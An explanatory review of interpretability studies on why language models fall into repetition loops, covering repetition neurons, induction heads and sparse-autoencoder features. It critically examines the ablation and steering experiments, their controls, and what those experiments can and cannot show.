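# Repetition neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that drive looping in language models

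## What is a repetition loop, and how is one studied inside a model?

A repetition loop is a stretch of output in which a language model keeps writing the same sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes), or nearly the same statements, without being asked to. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) gives a typical example from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. In text that reads like a comment under a recipe, the writer has added more salt than the recipe called for, then a little more pepper, garlic powder, onion powder and oregano. The model then repeats the sentence "I also added a little more basil". The sentences before the loop already share a template, and the loop begins when the name of the seasoning, the last part that varied, stops changing.

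Human writers almost never do this. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported a consecutive sentence repetition rate of 0.02 percent in a large Wikipedia corpus. Language models, by contrast, loop readily. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token; 82 percent of the continuations fell into repetition. Recent models still loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. E2B, the smallest of the four, looped in seven of eight runs when asked for the 88 official constellations. In one run it got most of the first 47 entries right, then gave Volans for every entry from 48 to 88.

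Engineers can discourage loops from outside the model with a decoding penalty, a rule that lowers the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Other researchers find the internal components that are active during a loop, then switch them off or on to see whether the loop stops or starts. It is still an open question whether looping has its own mechanism or is ordinary copying that fails to stop. Models need to copy text to produce refrains, tables and quoted passages, and this useful kind of repetition is called benign repetition. If loops depend on the same mechanism, suppressing them may also damage benign repetition.

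### When repeated text counts as a loop

Hiraoka and Inui count a text as looping if the same 10-token sequence appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. Requiring equal intervals excludes stock phrases that happen to recur. The 100-token window limits the repeating cycle to about 45 tokens, since all three copies must fit inside it. They treat the second appearance as the start of the loop and discard texts with fewer than 50 tokens on either side of it, so that each text has some ordinary writing to compare with the looping.

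Mahaut and Franzon use a periodic condition instead. If w(t) is the token at position t, the output loops with cycle length n when there is some position T such that

w(t) = w(t + n) for all t ≥ T.

In the sequence a b c d e c d e c d e …, the condition holds from the third token on, with T = 3 and n = 3. The tokens before T can be anything. Real outputs end, so "for all t" in practice means until the end of the generation, which is at most 300 tokens long.

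Both rules require exact repetition, so neither catches the Volans list, where the entry number changes on every line. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore use two tests. A tight loop is a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. A soft loop is a run of at least four consecutive lines that are identical once list markers are removed. When they compared this detector with human judgments on 81 outputs, 88 percent of what it flagged was a loop, and it caught 82 percent of the loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out long working before they answer, and it requires much more repetition, with a 30-token sequence occurring at least 20 times.

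So loop rates from different studies are not directly comparable. An intervention that turns a verbatim loop into endless paraphrases of one statement will also be wrongly counted as a cure under any rule that checks exact tokens.

### How a model picks the next token

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities,

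p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model starts over with the longer text as its input.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A low temperature shifts probability toward the leading candidates, and top-p sampling restricts the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together add up to p.

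Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are: H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i). Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08. An entropy near zero means that the model is almost certain of the next token, though that token may still be a poor choice. In the loops that Mahaut and Franzon measured, entropy fell to low values as the cycles repeated.

Xu and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated sentence rises almost monotonically with the number of copies already in the context. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA-7B at first gives "A" a probability of 0.03 after the words "Answer is". That probability rises to almost 1.0 once the context holds several copies of "Answer is A".

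Sampling can break a loop early but is less likely to do so later, as the repeated tokens become more probable. If each token of a 10-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, sampling reproduces the whole sentence about once in a thousand tries. At 0.99 per token, it does so about nine times in ten. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can't break a loop by chance, but it doesn't guarantee a loop either. The input grows with every cycle, so the model never processes the same text twice, and the loop continues only if the model's internal computation makes the repeating token the most probable one each time.

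### The components inside

The models in these studies are transformers, which keep a running vector called the residual stream at each token position. This vector contains a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba). Every layer reads from the vector and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits. Because each layer's result is added to the vector, a researcher can remove one component's contribution from the sum and run the rest of the network without it.

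Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and earlier ones. It mixes what it reads at those positions and adds the result to the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when it puts much of its weight on that token's position.

A feed-forward network works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of units computes a number with an activation function, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Hiraoka and Inui call each output of the activation function a neuron. Gemma-2B, an early small Gemma model, has 16,384 neurons in each of its 18 layers, or 294,912 in total. A repetition neuron is one whose activation rises when text begins to repeat. Researchers then test whether it causes the repetition.

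The induction head is the obvious candidate among attention heads for driving repetition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat".

Take the sequence a b c d e c d e c and number the tokens from 1 to 9. The current token is the c at position 9. Earlier c's stand at positions 3 and 6, and each has a d after it, at positions 4 and 7. The induction head attends to these two d's and promotes d. In the small models where Olsson and colleagues worked out the circuit, this takes a pair of heads. One, in an earlier layer, copies into each position the identity of the token just before it, so that the d's at 4 and 7 both carry the information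 "preceded by c". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current c against that information. (Hiraoka and Inui also describe self-finding heads, which attend to the earlier c's themselves.)

If d wins and joins the text, the same rule applies at the next position, and the next:

| Current token | Earlier occurrences | Positions attended to | Token promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (position 9) | 3 and 6 | 4 and 7 | d |
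| d (position 10) | 4 and 7 | 5 and 8 | e |
| e (position 11) | 5 and 8 | 6 and 9 | c |

After these three steps the text ends in c again, with three earlier matches instead of two. The rule has no stopping condition. It also cannot start this loop, because the first e, at position 5, has no earlier occurrence to match, so something else must have led the model back to c. In the basil text, by contrast, the template supplies matches well before the loop begins. After "a little more", a head of this kind would have pepper, garlic, onion and oregano as competing continuations, and a second basil could be enough to favor basil.

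Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may also account for most in-context learning, the ability to do a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights. Their evidence is causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones. If they are right, the component best suited to keeping a loop going also supports an ability that users need.

### Sparse autoencoders and interventions

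Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model has more things to represent than it has dimensions, and that it spreads each of them over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to undo some of this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few of them. Training for accurate reconstruction under this limit pushes the dictionary toward patterns that recur in the model's activations. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient in the sum is its activation value.

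In the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the dictionary for each layer of Qwen3-8B holds about 64,000 features, and the SAE keeps only the 50 or 100 most active at any token. The reconstruction is approximate, and a feature's name is someone's interpretation of the texts that activate it. A "repetition feature" is one that a study has linked to repeated output.

Researchers intervene on neurons, heads and features in two main ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model generates text, at a strength the researcher sets.

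### Three claims, and what to compare them with

A study can claim that a component tracks repetition, that removing it (ablation) reduces repetition, or that forcing it on (steering) produces repetition. None of these claims implies the others. A neuron might respond to repeated text without affecting the output, and a feature might force a loop at several times its normal strength but play no part in loops that arise naturally. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context.

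The claim that a component tracks repetition is the easiest to make and to get wrong. When a text starts to repeat, the next token becomes easier to predict and the vocabulary narrows, and the activity of many components may shift at the same time. A search through 294,912 neurons for the largest shift will always return something, so randomly chosen components are needed to show how much shift is ordinary. The Qwen team plot a repetition feature of Qwen3-8B beside a random one. The repetition feature jumps at the onset of a loop and stays high, while the random feature stays near zero. This comparison is weak because at most 100 of some 64,000 features are active at any token, so a random feature would stay near zero on almost any text. A control drawn from the features active in the same response would have been a harder test.

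Removal experiments need a control because removing almost anything from a model can change what it writes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of a different behavior, removed a random direction from every layer of a model. The wording changed in 42 of 50 completions, but the behavior under study appeared in 19 of them, compared with 21 with no intervention. A verbatim loop may be easier to disrupt, since it is defined by its exact wording. An experiment should therefore measure how many more loops disappear when the chosen components are removed than when an equal number of random ones are. Hiraoka and Inui make this comparison for their neurons.

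Lazaridis and colleagues use a stricter test, comparing each chosen edit with five random edits of the same type and size in the same layer. In Gemma 4 E4B, removing three chosen neurons cut loops on held-out prompts and random seeds from 18 to 2 in 96 runs, and it beat all five random edits whether or not the model reasoned before answering. In the 26B model, the chosen edit cut loops from 9 to 6 in 96 runs, but the comparison showed that this modest drop was no better than what the random edits achieved.

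A failed ablation is also hard to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model can carry the same information in several features and at several positions, so ablating one of them understates its role. Lazaridis and colleagues saw something similar in E2B. Zeroing the three neurons in one layer that most promoted the loop reduced failures from 13 to 4 in 128 runs, but in those four the model still got stuck repeating the name of a constellation.

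Forcing a component on can reveal its effect even when other components do the same job, but it can also push activations to values they would rarely reach on their own. Hiraoka and Inui added 1.0 to the activations of repetition neurons and, in a separate run, to those of random neurons. The repetition neurons produced more loops, but the random ones also produced many, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states are another cause.

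Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, got a cleaner contrast with SAE features. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, on questions that ask for lists, their score for repeated words was 0.37 with no intervention. It stayed at 0.37 when they activated half of their randomly chosen "common" features, and rose to 0.68 when they activated the same number of repetition features. But they had already sorted the features using the same test, and counted a feature as common only if activating it left the score low, so their random sample excluded features that cause loops.

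A random control should also match the intervention in strength. The simplest way is to steer with a random direction of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in studying when models decline to answer, and finds that the random directions have no systematic effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which also studies behaviors other than looping, adds a control using random directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. This second control is more informative for loops because a random direction of equal length may disturb the model less than the chosen direction does, and the disturbance alone could cause the looping.

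## Which neurons become active in a loop, and do they cause it?

Hiraoka and Inui searched for neurons whose activity changes when a text begins to repeat, then switched those neurons off and on. They released the work in October 2024 and published it at a conference in April 2025. They studied four small models with between 172,032 and 327,680 neurons each: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B.

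Hiraoka and Inui had each model generate texts by drawing the first ten tokens at random and decoding the rest greedily. They discarded texts that didn't loop and continued until they had 1,000 looping texts from each model. The loops they studied therefore arose during generation, rather than from a passage that a researcher had pasted in several times.

### Scoring a neuron by the change in its activity

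For each neuron, Hiraoka and Inui average the activation over the 30 tokens before the onset of the loop (the start of the second copy) and over the 30 tokens from the onset on, across all 1,000 texts. The score is the difference:

Δ = (mean activation in the 30 tokens from the onset) − (mean activation in the 30 tokens before it).

Here is the calculation for one neuron, with invented numbers, only two texts and only three tokens on each side:

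| | Before the onset | From the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 |
| Text 2 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 1.2 |

This neuron gets Δ = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Hiraoka and Inui rank all neurons by Δ and call the top K "repetition neurons", for various values of K.

The position of the two windows partly guards against mistaking a neuron that responds to particular words for one that responds to repetition. If the repeated phrase is exactly 30 tokens long, the first window holds its first copy and the second window holds its second, so the words are identical and Δ reflects only the difference between writing a phrase and writing it again. With a 10-token phrase the match is worse, because the second window holds three copies while the first holds one copy and 20 tokens of other text. A neuron that responds to the word "basil" would then be more active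 in the second window of a loop about basil. Averaging over 1,000 texts on different subjects removes most of this effect, but a neuron that responds to something common in loops, such as the opening of a short sentence, could still have a high Δ.

The score also uses raw activation values, so a neuron that rises sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12, scores only 0.1, while one that rises by a tenth, from 5.0 to 5.5, scores 0.5. Because the score is an average over texts, a neuron that rises by 10 in one text out of ten and doesn't change in the others scores 1.0, the same as the steady neuron in the table. Neurons that stop activating when a loop begins rank at the bottom, and Hiraoka and Inui did not test them.

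### Where the high-scoring neurons are

When Hiraoka and Inui sort all of a model's neurons by Δ, a few score far higher than the rest. In Gemma-2B, the average activation of the four highest-scoring neurons keeps rising over the 30 tokens as the loop continues, rather than only jumping at the onset. Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that the neurons respond to recurring tokens, and they propose that strong activation leads the model to treat copying the earlier text as its task. The rise fits Xu and colleagues' finding that each further copy makes the next one more probable. But the activation of a neuron that only tracked how predictable the text had become would rise in the same way.

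Hiraoka and Inui take the top 0.5 percent of neurons in each model, about 1,475 in Gemma-2B. The last layer holds the most of them in all four models, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. The peaks clearly line up with those of the induction heads only in Gemma-2B. In the larger Gemma-7B, most of the high-scoring neurons are in the last layer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle neurons detect the repeating pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model copy it. They did not test this by switching off the two groups separately, and they list the difference between the groups as an open question. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), a follow-up that uses the same score, does vary the depth of the ablation.

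The distribution of repetition neurons across layers barely changes whether they are ranked using 50 looping texts or 5,000, and it stays roughly the same for windows of 15 tokens or more. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that a small sample is enough to find a similar set of neurons. That doesn't quite follow, because two rankings can have the same number of neurons in each layer without sharing any.

A neuron in the last layer could also get a high Δ while working against the loop, and zeroing it would then make the loop stronger. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 Small read 100-token passages that had each been pasted in twice. The last-layer neurons whose activation changed most during the second copy were "entropy neurons", which seem to raise the entropy of the model's predictions and so hold its confidence down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering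 Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, object that searches of this kind find middle and late layers because they detect repetition only once the signal is strong. In loops that they provoked with attack inputs, they found earlier traces in shallow layers.

### Switching the neurons off

For the ablation, Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts with each model. They went back to the first token of the second copy, set the repetition neurons to zero from there on, and let the model continue. They repeated this with different numbers of repetition neurons, and each time they also ran it with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

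Zeroing repetition neurons stopped more loops than zeroing random ones. It cut the number of looping texts by at most 25 percent. Tuning the method on Gemma-2B raised that to 35 percent, but at least 65 of the 100 texts still looped.

In one example where ablation stopped the loop, Gemma-2B was writing a list of short questions about what people love most about their homes, starting with the view, the location and the size and continuing through the garage and the driveway. It then repeated "The driveway?" over and over. With the top 600 repetition neurons set to zero, it wrote "The driveway?" once, then left the list without adding another item and went on to an ordinary paragraph about what one likes and dislikes in a home. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that some of the neurons copy the template (the word "the", a noun, a question mark) and others copy the word "driveway". If they are right,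 the same ablation might also cut short a list that a user had asked for.

To check whether zeroing the repetition neurons harmed ordinary writing, Hiraoka and Inui measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the actual next token, and a value of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Zeroing the repetition neurons raised perplexity moderately in the three English models, and more than zeroing random neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui call the damage acceptable because GPT-2 has a perplexity of 18.34 on the same text. This standard is lenient because GPT-2 dates from 2019. The better comparison is with the same model before the edit.

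In the Japanese model, zeroing even a small number of repetition neurons raised perplexity substantially. The researchers had picked these neurons from Japanese loops but measured perplexity on English text, so they suggest that repetition neurons may be specific to a language and serve another function in English. This is plausible, and it would mean that at least some repetition neurons are not used only for repetition.

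### Do these neurons cause 30 percent of the problem?

The comparison with random neurons supports a causal role for repetition neurons, in that some loops need them to continue. Hiraoka and Inui also infer from the figures of 25 and 35 percent that these neurons account for "roughly 30%" of the repetition problem, and they ask what causes the other 70 percent. But an ablation doesn't measure what share of the problem the neurons cause.

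Suppose we measure a group of neurons' share in causing loops by the percentage of loops that stop when we zero that group. If groups A and B can each keep a loop going alone, zeroing only one stops no loops, so each group's share is 0 percent, although zeroing both would stop every loop. If a loop needs both groups, zeroing either one stops every loop, so each group's share is 100 percent and the shares add up to 200 percent.

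The number also depends on what the researcher does to the neurons. In Gemma 4 E2B, zeroing three neurons left 4 of 13 loops. Lazaridis and colleagues also reversed the sign of the strongest neuron alone, so that its output worked against the repeated token, and no loops remained. Ablation effects therefore can't be read as the share of loops each set of neurons causes, because three neurons would then cause 69 percent of the loops and one of those three would cause all of them.

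The reported result for that single-neuron edit came from the same runs used to choose it, and the edit worked less well on new ones. With new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 runs, removing five and introducing three. The number of answers that came to a natural end fell from 90 to 81. A second version reverses the neuron a little less strongly and triples the output of another neuron that works against loops. It reduced loops from 6 to 1 on these runs, but it also caused more answers to run on to the token limit.

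Hiraoka and Inui's 35 percent has a similar problem. It is their best result in Gemma-2B after trying 12 sizes of the text collection and 10 window lengths, each with several numbers of zeroed neurons. They don't report testing that setting on new texts. If the true effect were 25 percent, a sample of 100 texts would usually show between 17 and 33 percent by chance, so the best of many attempts could easily be well above the true effect. Window lengths of 10 and 15 tokens gave the best results, which may be a real improvement, but confirming it would require new texts.

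The experiment could also understate the effect. A text that escapes its original loop and later falls into a different one still counts as looping. And if some of the zeroed neurons restrain looping, like the entropy neurons in GPT-2, zeroing them would cancel part of the benefit. The timing of the edit could make the effect look larger or smaller. The edit begins when the context holds a single copy of the phrase, and a loop that has already produced ten copies might be harder to stop. But the neurons were still working normally while the model wrote the text leading up to the loop.

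Zeroing the repetition neurons also prevented fewer loops in the larger Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B. The safest reading is that in these small models the neurons help sustain some loops, and that most loops can continue without them.

### Switching the neurons on

For the opposite test, Hiraoka and Inui collected 100 texts per model that did not loop, each 210 tokens long. They had the model generate these texts again and added 1.0 to the activation of the repetition neurons from the 51st token on.

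Activating more neurons made more texts loop. Random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer than repetition neurons did. This kind of edit can make a model lose much of its ability to predict normal English. Perplexity on ordinary text rose above 100 in Gemma-2B with 500 repetition neurons activated, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B with 800.

Adding 1.0 to random neurons may do less damage, because neurons differ in how much they normally vary. An extra 1.0 is an ordinary fluctuation for a neuron that varies between 0 and 5, but an extreme value for one that rarely exceeds 0.1. Hiraoka and Inui propose raising and lowering the activations gradually as a next step.

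In Gemma-7B, activating the repetition neurons had a large effect on repetition, but zeroing them had a small one. One would expect this if the neurons can make the model copy but other components can do so without them.

The most informative result may be a single example in which Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. It had written that a stainless steel drain adds a touch of class to a kitchen, and that stainless steel sinks are durable and easy to clean. The intervention started just after the model began a new sentence with "The". With and without the intervention, the model finished that sentence the same way, writing that the drain "is a great way to add a touch of class to your kitchen".

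Without the intervention, the model then wrote that the drain "is also very durable and easy to clean" and went on to explain what a stainless steel sink drain is. With the intervention, it instead copied its earlier sentence word for word, "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean", then repeated the sentence about a touch of class and kept alternating between the two.

The copied sentence comes from before the intervention. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons encourage the model to copy earlier output, and don't just make it produce tokens that are easy to repeat. The example supports this view of looping as a form of copying. But the undisturbed model was already reusing the touch-of-class phrase and paraphrasing the sentence about durability, so the intervention only had to turn a paraphrase into an exact copy. Hiraoka and Inui call the example typical, but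 they don't count how many of the induced loops went back to earlier text in this way.

### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the output

The name "repetition neuron" comes from *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Hiraoka and Inui, who were working independently at the same time, adopted the name. Wang and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to translate between English and German and between English and Chinese, with one example translation in the prompt. The model occasionally repeated a phrase until it reached the 400-token limit.

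They scored neurons with a method called integrated gradients, which measures what a neuron does to the model's output. Let a be the neuron's actual activation, and let f(x) be the probability that the model writes the second copy of the phrase when the neuron's activation is x and nothing else about the input changes. The score is

Attr = a ∫₀¹ f′(αa) dα.

To compute the score, one raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, measures how steeply the probability responds at each step, and adds up the responses. For a single neuron, the integral equals f(a) − f(0), which is how much the probability of the second copy would drop if one set that neuron to zero. With invented numbers, if the second copy has a probability of 0.70 with the neuron at its actual activation and 0.55 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15.

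Activation difference (Δ) and attribution can rank the same neurons quite differently. A neuron that becomes much more active in a loop but has no influence on the next tokens gets a high Δ and an attribution near zero. A neuron that supports the copying throughout, and is equally active before and after the onset, gets a Δ of zero and a high attribution. A neuron that suppresses repetition gets a negative attribution whether or not it becomes more active. Attribution is therefore closer to measuring whether a neuron causes the loop, but it takes more work to compute. Δ needs only recorded activations, and Hiraoka and Inui argue that their simpler method controls repetition about as well. Both scores consider one neuron at a time, so neither accounts for neurons that compensate for one another.

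Wang and colleagues recognized that a neuron could score high just because it helps write the phrase, whether or not the phrase is a repeat. To exclude such neurons, they also calculated attribution scores for the first copy. They took the 300 neurons that scored highest for the second copy, removed any that were also in the top 300 for the first, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons that remained. Zeroing these five reduced loops by 28 percent in English-to-German translation, but by only 9 percent in Chinese-to-English and 4 percent in English-to-Chinese.

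They then reasoned that neurons responsible for repetition shouldn't depend on the language, and kept only neurons that ranked high in every translation direction. They list five such neurons out of roughly 352,000 in the model. (When estimating the computation required, they give the number of edited neurons as 31 instead.) All five are between the 8th and the 17th of the model's 32 layers, whereas Hiraoka and Inui found most of theirs in the last layer. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but we would expect this pattern if many last-layer neurons change their activity in a loop without doing much to sustain it. Computing both scores on one model would settle whether that is the case.

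Zeroing the shared neurons gave the following results. The counts are approximate and follow from the published rates and the number of test prompts.

| Translation | Loop rate before | Looping outputs, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.18% | 5 → 3 | −39% |
| English to German | 1.41% | 47 → 34 | −28% |
| Chinese to English | 0.35% | 41 → 31 | −26% |
| English to Chinese | 1.46% | 182 → 147 | −19% |

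The largest percentage in the table comes from two translations. The test set also used each source sentence five or six times with different examples in the prompt, so the outputs are not independent. Wang and colleagues compared the attention heads they edited for another purpose with random heads, but they report no such comparison for the repetition neurons. Zeroing any five neurons might therefore have caused some of the reduction, although five is very few.

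The edit hardly changed translation quality. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, moved by less than 1 percent in every translation direction, and results on five general benchmarks stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the edit is harmless, but it doesn't show much benefit because loops were too rare to affect the average. A loop still ruins the translation it occurs in. From English to Chinese, looping outputs had a BLEU score of about 2, compared with 29 for outputs without errors.

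The edit also worked with five other wordings of the English-to-Chinese prompt, cutting loops by 47 to 61 percent, more than with the wording Wang and colleagues had used to find the neurons. The method did not carry over to the larger LLaMA2-13B. When they repeated the whole procedure on that model, loops disappeared in one translation direction, where there were only about two, fell by 14 percent in another, stayed level in a third, and rose from 0.09 to 0.14 percent of outputs in the fourth. They call the method unstable for repetition at this size.

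### The same neurons in every loop?

Both methods look for neurons that many loops have in common. Hiraoka and Inui average over 1,000 texts, while Wang and colleagues intersect their rankings. Some evidence suggests that individual loops also depend on neurons of their own. In a further test, Wang and colleagues looked only at translations that looped and chose neurons separately for each one, according to their effect on the first repeated token. Editing these neurons removed 61 percent of the loops in Chinese-to-English translation, compared with 26 percent for the shared neurons. Part of this gap is expected because they tested each edit on the same text they had used to choose it.

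Lazaridis and colleagues found the same thing more directly. They ranked neurons with a faster variant of integrated gradients, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient at that activation without computing gradients at intermediate steps. Then they compared the rankings from different loops in the same model. Even when two loops started from the same prompt, their top 100 neurons had only about 10 in common in Gemma 4 E4B and about 20 in the 31B model.

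Intersecting the rankings, which had helped Wang and colleagues, did little in the 31B model. Lazaridis and colleagues used two prompts that ask for the episodes of a television series, *Firefly* or *The Wire*. The model tended to get stuck on a different episode title for each prompt. Removing only the neurons that ranked high for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs, compared with 13 before the edit. Removing the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* together with the top 100 for *The Wire* left no loops, but they measured this on the same runs they used to choose the edit. They don't take this as proof of two separate circuits, and rankings this unstable may contain a lot of noise. But if each loop depends partly on its own neurons, a ranking averaged over 1,000 texts would miss many of them, and most loops would continue after removing the top-ranked neurons, as they did in Hiraoka and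 Inui's experiment.

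## Which sparse-autoencoder features make a model repeat itself?

Zeroing a neuron that helps sustain a loop also removes everything else the neuron does, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream poses a similar problem because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out, there is little reason to expect its features to line up with single coordinates.

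Researchers therefore turned to features, because an SAE can find far more features than there are neurons. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an SAE found more than 4,000 features in a layer with 512 neurons. If looping has its own mechanism, there might be a feature that only drives looping. Yao and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs that other groups had trained on these models' residual streams.

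### How an SAE splits up an activation, and how steering changes it

Let x be the residual stream at one token. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

W_enc and b_enc are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features,

x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b_dec is a learned constant. Training minimizes the loss

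L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β S(f(x)) + α L_aux.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. S penalizes using many features, for example by adding up their activations, and β sets the strength of that penalty. L_aux is an extra term that only some designs need. Other SAEs enforce sparsity in the encoder. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two such designs. Top-K keeps only the K largest activations, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

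In a small example with two dimensions and three features, the feature directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (2.4, 3.2) equals both 2.4 d₁ + 3.2 d₂ and 4 d₃, so both reconstructions are perfect. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 5.6 for the first and 4 for the second, so training favors the single feature.

To steer with feature i, Yao and colleagues add a multiple of its direction:

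x′ = x + λ dᵢ.

With λ = 2 and the first feature, the vector in the example becomes (4.4, 3.2). To deactivate a feature, they set its activation to 0.01, which amounts to adding (0.01 − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ. Deactivating a feature that is already inactive therefore changes almost nothing, whereas steering can introduce a feature into a text where it would never have appeared.

The strength of the steering is unclear. Yao and colleagues describe λ as 1.5 to 2 times the feature's original activation, and then set λ = 2. If λ multiplied the activation on the current text, steering an inactive feature would have no effect, because its activation is zero. Yet in one of their examples, a feature for periods of time, presumably inactive on physics text, dominated an answer about physics. They may have added a fixed amount or a multiple of some reference activation, and these could differ greatly in strength.

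### A score for repetition

Searching through thousands of features requires an automatic measure of repetition. To choose one, Yao and colleagues built 5,500 repetitive texts from 1,000 samples of a chat dataset. In 4,500 of the texts, an answer runs normally for N tokens and then repeats a group of M tokens. They used 15 values of N (from 0 to 140), three values of M (1, 2 and 5) and 100 texts for each combination. The other 1,000 texts repeat a whole answer five times. They used all 5,500 texts only to compare measures, and searched for features using real questions.

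Yao and colleagues compared three measures of repetition: the share of repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens), the overlap between segments of a text, and the entropy of its words. When a whole answer repeated, the n-gram score differed from that of the original text by 0.95, entropy by 0.4 and segment overlap by only 0.1. They chose the n-gram score with n = 1, which counts single tokens, because it still clearly detected repetition that started late and because they considered the scores of ordinary text too low to be useful when n was 2, 3 or 4.

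That second reason is odd, because a loop detector should score ordinary text near zero. The 0.95 gap probably also belongs to longer sequences. The score can't exceed 1, so a gap that large means ordinary text scored 0.05 or less, but ordinary answers later get single-token scores between 0.15 and 0.37.

If c(t) is the number of times token t occurs, the published formula is

R = Σ c(t)ʷ over tokens with c(t) > 1, divided by Σ c(t)ʷ over all tokens,

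where w is a weight whose value Yao and colleagues don't give. The scores in their appendix appear to come from a simpler calculation. Seven of the eight scores in their case studies equal the number of words that had already occurred in the printed text, divided by the total number of words. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the Golden Gate Bridge has 42 words, including the question. Seven of them had occurred before ("Golden", "Gate", "Bridge", "is", "San", "in" and "the"), and the reported score is 7/42 = 0.167. The published formula with w = 1 gives 0.33.

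If the main experiments used the same calculation, the score has two weaknesses as a measure of looping. It ignores word order, so a loop scores the same as a random shuffle of its words. It also counts words that the answer takes from the question, so a model that copies a 12-word question once and then stops would score about 12/24 = 0.5 without looping.

### Choosing the layers and testing the features

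Steering every feature in every layer would take too long, so Yao and colleagues first looked for the layers that contribute most to repetition. They gave the models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and compared the logit of "Jack", which continues the repetition, with that of "Jackson", which breaks it. Each of these tokens has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. Yao and colleagues subtracted the direction for "Jackson" from the direction for "Jack" and took the dot product of the result with the residual stream at each layer:

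contribution of layer ℓ = residual(ℓ) · (direction of "Jack" − direction of "Jackson").

A large positive value means that the vector at that layer favors "Jack". One of the eight prompts of this kind repeats "Time is always measured in seconds" twice and continues with "Time is always". For this prompt, the comparison is between "measured" and "limited".

Every prompt already contains the repetition, so an ordinary induction head would also favor the "correct" answer. This step therefore finds layers involved in copying, whether or not looping has a separate mechanism. It may also be biased toward late layers. If residual(ℓ) is the running total, as the formula suggests, each layer's score includes everything that earlier layers added. Three layers that add 1, 4 and 1 would score 1, 5 and 6, so the last would rank first even though the middle one added the most.

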